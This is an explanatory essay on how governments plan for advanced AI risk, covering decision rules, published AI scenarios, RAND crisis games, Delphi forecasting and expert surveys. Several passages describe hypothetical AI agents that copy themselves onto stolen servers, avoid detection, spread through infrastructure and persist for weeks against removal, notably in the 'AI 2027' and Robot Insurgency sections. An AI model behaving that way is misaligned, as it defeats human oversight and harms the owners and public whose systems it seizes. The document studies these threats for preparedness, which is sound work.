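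Two advisers who put the danger at 5 and 30 per cent would choose the same policy, so they can stop arguing. Advisers who say 30 and 45 per cent need only settle whether the chance is above or below 37 per cent. The thresholds change if the first two futures are not equally likely. If slow progress is three times as likely as fast progress with working safeguards, voluntary testing is best when *p* is below about 6 per cent, and mandatory testing is best between about 6 and 41 per cent.

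The government can also improve mandatory testing, which does worst when safeguards fail. Suppose officials add a power to impose deployment limits quickly if certain signposts appear. Preparing for this adds slightly to the loss in every future, and the losses become 12, 22 and 40. The largest regret falls to 12. With the first two futures again equally likely, the revised policy has the lowest expected loss whenever *p* is between about 9 and 61 per cent, so people who disagree widely about the danger could still support it. These results depend on officials noticing the signposts in time. If they usually act too late, the figure of 40 is too low.

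### What recent AI scenarios claim

Most of the AI scenarios that RAND and official bodies published in 2025 and 2026 do not include probabilities. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Either one country or group is well ahead in developing AGI, or several are racing closely. In both cases, AGI may strengthen the United States, strengthen its adversaries or weaken both, or something may stop its development, such as the war in "Mushroom Cloud Computing".

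Pavel and colleagues chose these futures for their impact rather than their likelihood, and revised them after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They drew on assumption-based planning to spell out what each future depends on. One future, in which a coalition of democracies leads, depends on allies cooperating to restrict exports of advanced chips and on developers making AGI reliable. Dewar's procedure tests an existing plan, whereas Pavel and colleagues start from the futures and recommend no policy, so an official can take from their work a list of conditions to watch but not a plan.

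The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI systems in mid-2030 succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 4 hours. The task length rises to 2 days if progress slows, 24 days if it continues at the recent pace, and more than a month if it accelerates. The 4-hour figure assumes a plateau at twice the 2025 level. The slower scenario assumes that each doubling of task length takes 30 per cent longer than the one before, and the accelerating scenario assumes that each doubling is 10 per cent quicker.

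The experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected slower or continued progress, but all of them considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence rules out none of the four scenarios. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues present the scenarios alongside forecasts on narrower questions. In one pilot study, forecasters who specialise in AI gave a median chance of 20 per cent that, within the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it recently had in six. Skilled generalist forecasters gave 8 per cent. These forecasts give some idea of how likely acceleration is, but not a probability for the OECD's whole scenario.

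One of the OECD's numbers went out of date almost at once. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, cites METR measurements showing that this length had reached 12 hours by February 2026, when the OECD published its paper. Progress could stall later at a higher level, as Hobbs and colleagues allow. But for a ministry whose plans relied on AI staying near its 2025 level, the 12-hour figure was already a signpost that this assumption was failing.

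The British scenarios come closest to the way RAND uses scenarios to test plans. The Government Office for Science describes five futures without estimating how likely each one is. It leaves UK government action out of all of them so that a department can add its own policy and work out what would change. It reports that departments across government used its previous set to test policies, which shows that officials found the scenarios useful but not that their decisions improved.

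Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) claimed much more for their detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, stating, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." In the scenario, a fictional company automates its own AI research, and its systems overtake humans at every task during 2027. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

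They have revised their dates several times since. In November 2025 they added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. A median can fall later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent.

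Their forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) brought their dates slightly closer in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and added new forecasting methods, partly because nobody knew what length of task would amount to full automation. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. They relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. This put the speed-up due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. METR's range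 was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for accuracy and gave numbers, so anyone can check how accurate they were. The OECD's scenarios are harder to score because they range from a plateau in AI progress to AI that surpasses people, and almost any outcome in 2030 will resemble one of them. Pavel and colleagues never said that their futures were likely, so it is fairer to judge such work by whether it leads someone to find and fix a weakness in a policy. Outsiders rarely see enough of a government's planning to know whether that has happened.

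### Does detail mislead?

A story usually becomes less likely with each added detail, but readers tend to find a detailed story more likely. If a scenario needs ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. Both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, yet the second group's estimate was more than three times the first group's.

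*AI 2027* is particularly open to this objection because it follows one story for most of its length and has a year in its title. Its writers added the November 2025 note to prevent misunderstandings about when they expected AGI.

In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland agrees that vague statements are more likely to be true, but sees value in working things out in detail and offering specific hypotheses, even unlikely ones. People can later find out which details were wrong, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did when they graded the predictions for 2025.

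Detail can also correct the opposite mistake. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1962 of a tendency among planners "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". An official who has never pictured an AI system copying itself onto stolen servers may treat it as impossible. A concrete story makes the possibility harder to dismiss, but it may also lead the official to overestimate its likelihood. Reading several incompatible scenarios gives some protection against this, because they cannot all come true.

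### The future nobody wrote down

Any short list of futures leaves most of them out. In 2023 the Government Office for Science chose five uncertainties about AI and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. Its team removed the implausible ones, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most varied and informative, and the other eight were dropped. Pavel and colleagues and Hobbs and colleagues both admit that their sets are incomplete.

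Gaps in a set of scenarios can also follow a pattern. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that much thinking about AI has focused on the extremes of human extinction and radical abundance. Jackson describes four futures in between, where damaging accidents are common and offset some of the economic gains from AI. A country that planned only for the extremes might neglect its ability to recover from frequent, moderate failures. Jackson thinks this ability could decide who gains most from AI in the long run.

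Simulating thousands of futures helps with this, but only for the uncertainties included in the model. Assumption-based planning works better because analysts look for what could break the plan, without having to imagine every way that could happen. For example, a hospital that can run for a week without its computers is better prepared for an AI-enabled attack, a faulty update or a flood, and planners don't have to write a scenario for each. The method works best for plans whose weak points are easy to find, and would be less useful against a danger that made the whole plan irrelevant.

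### Whose losses?

Mandatory testing was the best choice in the example partly because of the losses assumed in the table. If the loss from hard limits when progress is slow were 20 instead of 35, their largest regret would fall to 20 and they would become the best choice under Savage's rule. They would also have a lower expected loss than mandatory testing once *p* exceeded 25 per cent, instead of 37. Someone who wanted a particular answer could probably find reasonable-looking losses to support it.

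Analysts usually respond by treating the losses as uncertain too, and reporting how far they can move before the choice changes. Under Savage's rule, the choice switches to hard limits when the loss they cause in the slow future drops below 30. Economists can study what such limits would cost, which is easier than studying the probability of a catastrophe. Analysts can also report deaths, lost income and lost freedom separately, so that officials rather than modellers decide how to weigh them.

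Savage's rule has another flaw, which better estimates would not fix. If a complete ban on new AI models is added to the table, with losses of 90, 90 and 0, its largest regret is 90, so the government would not choose it. But the ban lowers the best possible loss when safeguards fail from 30 to 0, which raises the largest regret of mandatory testing to 60 and leaves that of hard limits at 35. Hard limits now rank above mandatory testing only because the table includes a policy the government would reject. Expected losses do not have this problem, so it is sensible to use regret to find weak points and to check any final choice in other ways.

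Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that scenarios without probabilities cannot support real trade-offs, and they want estimates of likelihood and severity for each path from hazard to harm. The 37 per cent threshold partly answers this objection, since it shows that a government can make a trade-off without a precise estimate. But someone still has to judge whether *p* is above or below the threshold, and when *p* may be close to it, the forecasting that Touzet and colleagues want is unavoidable.

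### Preparing for an agent that will not go away

The same reasoning applies when advisers disagree about how likely an AI agent is to operate for a month on computers without their owners' permission before December 2028. Suppose a government could set up a team to find and remove such agents, at a cost of 3 units whether or not one appears. An agent that would last a month without the team would do 40 units of damage, but only 10 with the team in place. The team would prevent 30 units of damage if such an agent appeared, so it is worth its cost if the chance of that is above 10 per cent. Advisers who put the chance at 15 and 60 per cent can agree to pay for it.

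If the team could cut the damage only from 40 to 30, the threshold would rise to 30 per cent and those two advisers would disagree again. The government might therefore learn more by having the team practise on a test network than by commissioning another forecast.

*AI 2027* also suggests a signpost. In the scenario's January 2027 section, a company's safety team finds that its new model might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, but nobody knows how well it would manage over the following weeks. Practice on a test network could show this too. If an agent was still running after a week, the government could give the removal team more staff and require companies that rent out powerful computers to check their customers more carefully, even if its advisers still disagreed about the odds.

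## Crisis games: RAND's exercises on advanced AI

A government that had paid for a removal team might still lose days deciding who had the authority to send it in. Tabletop exercises, in which players act as officials and talk through a crisis, are good at exposing such problems.

RAND has run games about political crises since the 1950s. Its AI exercises use a format called the Day After, which dates from a study of nuclear proliferation for the US Air Force. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes how teams had to work out a policy after someone had used a nuclear weapon against the United States, an ally or another country.

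In the AI version, 10 to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. The exercise lasts two hours and needs no preparation. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss their aims and the options their staff have prepared. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse. The players respond again and then judge how well they did the first time. Some groups finish by discussing what anyone could have done earlier to prevent the crisis.

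Note-takers record the discussion. Analysts then compare the notes from several runs to see which judgements the players' decisions depended on, and which capabilities and plans the players wished they had. RAND's Rich Girven reported in autumn 2025 that the team had run 52 of these exercises, called Infinite Potential, using nine scenarios. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

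### Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the RAND scenario closest to loss of control. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their goals are unknown.

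The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking it for close technical cooperation, so blaming the wrong party in the first week could rule out the response needed in the second.

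The players therefore looked for actions that made sense whoever was responsible, much as analysts do in robust decision making. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But in all four runs they doubted that the government could shut down such machines on a wide scale, or even knew which ones to shut down first.

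In the second turn, players wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks the government would need to organise its response. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to help destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

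The scenario hid the attacker and invited the players to discuss who it was, so it is not surprising that they talked about attribution. The conflict between the responses is more informative because it follows from what each response involves, and a reader can check that reasoning without relying on the game. It also leads to practical suggestions, such as agreeing a back channel with China on rogue AI agents before anyone needs it.

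Most of the players were analysts, from RAND and elsewhere, rather than people who had worked in government:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |

Analysts made up 33 of the 50 players, and nine of the 12 in the third run were junior. An analyst who says that the government has no plan may not know about a secret one. But the fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials, and they had the same doubts about a shutdown, so the gap in planning is probably real.

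### A pandemic, a race and a national champion

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, April 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. The risk of a natural pandemic would justify much of that spending too, so a minister who doubted the AI part of the scenario could still support it.

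In the Two Moonshots scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has already reached AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, over six runs, players' advice followed from what they feared most. Those who worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. The exercise revealed this disagreement but could not settle it, because both sides were arguing about what AGI would do once it existed. The series also includes a scenario called Cyber Surprise.

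RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, ran exercises in this format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members, which largely avoided the problem of analysts standing in for government. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisis in which criminals use a model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had funded the developer, so acting against the developer meant admitting a mistake. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

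The officials had no agreed threshold for when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing that they could have spent responding. They also could not independently assess the model and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. A government can check for both problems and start to fix them the day after the exercise.

### Intelligence Rising

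A Day After exercise follows a script. Players who order a strike in the first turn receive the same news in the second as players who order talks, and nobody plays the opponent. The exercise can therefore show that officials lack a plan, but not how an opponent would react to one.

In Intelligence Rising, a game about an AI race that researchers at Cambridge and Oxford began developing in the late 2010s, teams compete against each other. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Two teams represent governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two represent technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among technologies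 on a chart, some of which unlock others. Teams make these decisions without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep actions secret. The facilitator then works out all the results at once, sometimes by rolling dice. If a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, a dice roll usually helps determine whether it is safe.

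Some patterns recurred. Companies raced, and governments mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. Teams stole each other's models or research secrets. When one side was about to win, the runner-up often attacked to stop it. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but at least one party often broke it. When a team was about to deploy the most advanced AI, the facilitator almost always offered the team a chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team ever accepted. Good endings nearly always required rivals to cooperate.

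Some of these findings partly reflect the game's rules. The designers deliberately made companies pull ahead and create problems unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments fell behind. Teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, when waiting could no longer help them win. A real company would also face competitive pressure, but it would have to consider what happened to it afterwards.

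The players' assumptions also affect the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that players acting as the Chinese government took safety at least as seriously as those acting as the American government. But most players came from Europe and North America, and hardly any games took place in Asia, so the observation is better evidence of how educated Westerners imagine China than of how China would behave.

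### What the results are evidence of

RAND scripted the deaths and the agents' escape in Robot Insurgency, so repeating the exercise would not show how likely they are. The scenario was set in late 2025 and early 2026, and the absence of such an attack in that period does not count against the exercise. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

Players may forget this after two vivid hours. RAND analysts were already arguing about such problems in 1964, when Robert Levine, Thomas Schelling and William Jones circulated drafts on the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games. Levine worried, among other things, that players would come to think the scenario they had played was more probable than all the ones they had not. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), he republished the whole exchange in 1991 because the issues still seemed relevant.

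A game gives much better evidence about missing plans, missing information and unclear authority than about whether a particular response would work. If 12 people playing cabinet members cannot work out who may order a company to switch off its delivery robots, an official can check the law to find out whether anyone has that power. The players have raised a question that nobody had thought to ask, and officials can answer it without relying on the game. When players try a response, however, the designers or the facilitator decide what happens.

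The result of a game can depend heavily on who plays it. In the 1950s, RAND's mathematicians and social scientists both developed games about nuclear conflict. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) recounts that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in these games, while the social scientists held back. RAND addresses this problem by keeping its AI exercises short and easy to run, so that many kinds of people can take part. This helps only if analysts report the differences between groups as well as what the groups had in common.

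The people who write the scenario have at least as much influence as the players. Smith and colleagues say they emphasised loss of control because the potential harm is so large, although it is unclear how it would come about. They also supplied the courses of action that the players discussed. In *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games*, Brown and Paxson (1975) compared earlier RAND games with later events. They found that the main reasons the results differed from reality included too limited a menu of choices and unforeseen changes in policy and technology. The results of an AI game could differ from reality for the same reasons.

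Three people who helped create Intelligence Rising also ran the game and interpreted the results, and they acknowledge that this could have biased their conclusions. They completed the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. To limit the bias, each wrote down conclusions separately before a colleague who had not run any of the games led them in comparing these. They would like other teams to build rival games and share the results, which would be a better test than repeating their own game.

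Repeating a game makes it less likely that agreement between groups is due to chance. If only half of all possible groups would ask for a back channel to China, four groups would still all ask for one about one time in 16, so agreement across the four runs of Robot Insurgency is suggestive at best. With ten groups, the chance falls below one in a thousand. But this calculation assumes that the groups are a fair sample of the people who would be in charge, and more runs can't correct a slanted script. Smith and colleagues do not try to say which policies are best, and plan to do so only after many more runs. They also propose giving some future groups an extra capability, such as rapid attribution, to see whether it changes their decisions.

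### The warning from the SIGMA games

A game may have no effect even when its result proves correct. The Pentagon ran a series of political and military games about Vietnam, called SIGMA, between 1962 and 1967. In the April 1964 game, SIGMA I-64, the American team bombed North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the war in the South. The Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* records three teams of about 15 players each, with umpires free to judge the outcome of each move.

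Harold Ford, a CIA officer who was there, describes the game in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*. The bombing did not work, and by the end North Vietnam had taken heavy damage but was still increasing its pressure on the South. The Americans could either expand the war and risk bringing in China, or back down and lose credibility. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, furiously claimed that someone had rigged the game. More senior officials played it again that September, with a similar result. The United States began sustained bombing early in 1965, and the war went much as it had in the games.

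Schneider and Ganz (2024), in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, found that the games made CIA director John McCone and George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, less confident in bombing and escalation. National Security Advisor McGeorge Bundy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara dismissed the games. Sources differ on whether the results reached President Johnson. Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that they went further than McNamara. But Robert Johnson, a State Department official who led a 1964 study that included a war game, believed the president had probably read the study's results, according to Kempster (1985), in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*.

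Robert Johnson also said that the warning failed because the study could not offer another strategy that would prevent a communist victory, and policymakers who would not accept a negotiated settlement felt they had no alternative. AI exercises have the same problem. A minister who hears that the government cannot shut down a rogue agent will want to know what to buy or whom to put in charge, and may ignore the finding if nobody can answer. Publishing the results, as RAND does, makes them harder to suppress, but Schneider and Ganz noted in 2024 that well-publicised games about defending Taiwan had not yet led the United States to enlarge its munitions stocks.

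SIGMA is weaker evidence that games predict well. People remember it because it was right. In March 1964, before the April game, intelligence officers working with Robert Johnson had already concluded from ordinary analysis that bombing would probably fail. Intelligence officers also played on several of the teams, so the result may have reflected what some players already believed. LeMay's complaint was also hard to answer at the time, because the umpires did decide how much difference the bombing made, and only the war showed that they had been about right.

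### Who would order the clean-up?

A game could reveal delays that would make an AI agent more likely to operate for a month on computers without their owners' permission before December 2028, but it could not show how likely this is. A two-turn exercise might begin with a server rental company finding an agent on ten customers' machines. The players would be the company, the agent's developer, the police and the national cyber agency. They would have to decide whether this is a crime or an accident, who may enter the customers' machines, and whether to remove the agent at once or watch it first to learn where else it has spread.

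Suppose, as in the simple model used for net assessment, that owners clear 10 per cent of the remaining machines each day and the agent gains no new ones. If owners start immediately, and clearing one machine has no effect on the others, the chance that at least one copy is still running after 30 days is about 35 per cent. If the players spend the first ten days arguing about authority, the chance rises to about 73 per cent, even though the agent is no more capable.

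A two-hour game can reveal that nobody has the authority to decide, but it cannot measure those ten days, because the players can settle in a minute what would take real lawyers a week. The government could then hold a drill in which the same organisations use their real telephone numbers and legal forms, and time how long they take to get permission to clear one server.

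## Delphi and the record of expert technology forecasts

A drill can show how quickly officials would remove a rogue AI agent, but not how likely such an agent is to appear. Governments usually ask experts to estimate that likelihood. In a meeting, experts may defer to the most senior person or stick to an opinion they have defended in front of colleagues. RAND researchers developed Delphi in the early 1950s to collect a group's judgement without having its members meet.

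### Seven experts and a bombing plan

In RAND's first Delphi study, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to think like Soviet planners and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cripple American arms production. Only an atomic war could have tested these estimates. RAND had earlier looked for the best way to combine the tips of horse-racing experts, which it could check within a day. The Delphi work stayed secret for about a decade, until Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described it in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*.

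The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in how well buildings and machinery withstand attack, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. Each bomb had a yield of 20 kilotons, about the same as the one dropped on Nagasaki.

The experts worked separately, each answering a questionnaire and explaining their reasoning. Dalkey and Helmer then passed on points that other members had raised, without saying who had raised them, and asked again. The estimates moved closer together over several rounds, and the highest final estimate was 360 bombs.

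Helmer later described a more standard procedure, with four questionnaires, in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967). After each round, the organisers work out the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. Experts whose answers fall outside this range can defend or change them, and the others see their arguments before answering again.

### Does agreement mean accuracy?

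Experts' answers in a Delphi exercise usually converge. In *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968), the spread of answers was wide in the first round and mostly narrowed with each later round. The answers would converge even if the experts learned nothing from each other.

Suppose five experts answer 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600, and in each later round everyone moves halfway towards the median on a ratio scale. The highest answer is 16 times the lowest at first, four times after one round and twice after two, while the median stays at 400. If the true answer is 1,600, the expert who had it right has dropped to about 566 after two rounds, and the group looks much more certain than at the start.

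Feedback improves the result only if people who know less revise their answers further than people who know more, so the experts' reasons matter more than their numbers. If the fifth expert points out that the factories are more widely scattered than the others assumed, two of them may raise their answers, which will raise the median.

In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) compared anonymous feedback with face-to-face discussion by asking groups, mainly of students, questions with known answers. Anonymous feedback made the group's estimate more accurate more often than not, while discussion tended to make it less accurate. These results may not apply to forecasts about AI, because someone in the group may half remember the answer to a factual question and pull the others towards it, which can't happen when the question is what AI companies will do in 2028.

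Harold Sackman, also at RAND, was much harsher. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), he called conventional Delphi "an unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique". He complained that organisers had no consistent way of deciding who counted as an expert, that laymen often gave the same answers as experts, and that feedback could act as group pressure. He wanted properly tested questionnaires instead. Delphi's users have since answered some of these criticisms by publishing their selection rules and the full spread of answers, but the only way to check a panel's accuracy is to compare its forecasts with what happened.

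### What became of the forecasts

Theodore Gordon and Helmer published RAND's best-known Delphi study in 1964. Their panels estimated when advances in automation, weapons, space travel and other fields would arrive. They correctly expected people to land on the Moon by about 1970, but they also expected a permanent Moon base by the early 1980s and a crewed Mars landing a few years later, neither of which has happened. They expected machines to translate languages in the 1970s, several decades too early.

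The space forecasts failed mostly because governments stopped paying. In 1964 an engineer could predict fairly well how long a Mars rocket would take to build, but not whether Congress would still want one after the Moon landing. The translation forecast failed because the panel underestimated how hard the problem was.

In *The Year 2000*, Kahn and Wiener also listed a hundred innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that eight reviewers had found that fewer than half arrived on time. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communications were right, a far higher share than in any other field.

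In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed 1990s forecasts about the military technology of 2020 more favourably, rating their overall accuracy as quite high. They too found that forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new ways of moving or destroying things.

The forecasts about computers probably succeeded in large part because chips improved steadily, so it was safe to assume that anything limited by computing power would become possible. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI capabilities, but less so for forecasts of catastrophe, which also depends on what criminals, companies and governments do.

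### How the scoring changes the score

The two reviews are hard to compare because they covered different forecasts and used different judges, and a success rate depends heavily on the scoring rules. Suppose that out of 100 forecasts, 40 come true on time, 20 come true a few years late and 40 fail. A judge who counts only the forecasts that came true on time finds a success rate of 40 per cent, while one who also counts the late ones finds 60 per cent. If the second judge also excludes 20 of the failures as too vague to assess, the rate rises to 60 out of 80, or 75 per cent.

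A success rate also rewards people for predicting things that were going to happen anyway. Forecasts with probabilities allow a better test. The Brier score, which researchers have also used on intelligence forecasts, is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower scores are better. If five of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each a 90 per cent chance averages 0.41, which is worse than the 0.25 averaged by one who gave each a 50 per cent chance.

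Even this score is of little help with rare disasters. If an event has a 1 in 100 chance each time, a forecaster who always says 1 per cent will average 0.0099 in the long run, and one who always says it is impossible will average 0.0100. A logarithmic score separates them, because it gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls an event impossible if it then happens. But that penalty comes only after the disaster, so it cannot help anyone choose between the two forecasters beforehand.

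### What 272 experts said about AI

The largest recent Delphi on AI ran in three rounds from September to November 2025. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of the experts completed every round. The panel included specialists from the British and South Korean AI safety institutes, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

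For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies took no new measures, and again assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones. Between Delphi rounds, they saw the spread of answers and each other's reasons, with names removed.

Without new measures, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Their estimates were 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and about 17 per cent for AI that pursues the wrong goals. With practical measures, the first two estimates fell to about 12 per cent and the third to about 9 per cent. No risk fell below 5 per cent.

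These figures are high partly because the definition of catastrophe is broad. It includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equally large harm to something like democracy or privacy. Cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars by some estimates, so AI might push losses past the threshold without any single disaster. Forecasters in tournaments with much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, gave estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030.

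Readers also cannot simply add the risks together. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85 per cent. But the categories overlap, since a biological weapon designed with AI could count under either of the top two, and one disaster could involve several other categories. If they overlapped completely, the total could be as low as the largest single figure, 21.5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a total and warn against inferring a high one.

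The figures may also be too high because experts rated only the risks they knew about, and people who study a danger may be unusually worried about it. The number of responses therefore varied by risk, from 34 to 163. Even after three rounds, the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. They often agreed on who is responsible for preventing harm, usually naming governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. Given the possible bias and the disagreement, the ranking of risks is more useful than the percentages, and a ministry could reasonably use it to decide which dangers to study first.

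### Officials put a number on loss of control

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed people closer to government for *AI and the Future of National Security*. They sent 350 invitations through professional networks and received 111 responses between April and July 2026. Of the respondents, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government. This was a single survey rather than a Delphi, so respondents did not see each other's answers.

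The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33 per cent. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, and they clustered towards the two ends. About a quarter of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Of the 56 who also named the highest risk they would accept, 61 per cent put the actual risk in the same range as that limit or a higher one.

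The median of 33 per cent is a poor summary because many respondents chose numbers far from it. They may also have interpreted the question differently. Some wrote about people gradually handing decisions to AI until nobody remembers how to make them, which is much more likely than a system breaking out and resisting shutdown. A second round could have shown how much of the disagreement came from the wording. The sample may lean towards people who were already worried about AI, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the work.

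The survey is still useful evidence of what officials believe, and so of what they may be willing to fund. It is weak evidence about the risk itself, because few officials have inside knowledge of unreleased models.

### Estimating an attack step by step

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, asks experts about the parts of a risk instead of the whole. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model calculates the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage a successful attempt causes.

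In a hypothetical case, 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 5 per cent of attempts succeed and each success causes $200,000 in damage, for a total of $10 million a year. If AI raises all four factors by half, the total rises about fivefold, to $51 million. Modest help at several points can therefore multiply into a large increase in damage.

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing several steps, such as getting into a network and then gaining control of more machines. For each step, experts take a hacking task from a standard test and estimate how likely criminals would be to succeed if they had an AI model that could do that task but nothing harder. When a new model comes out, analysts can use its test score to look up an estimate of the risk.

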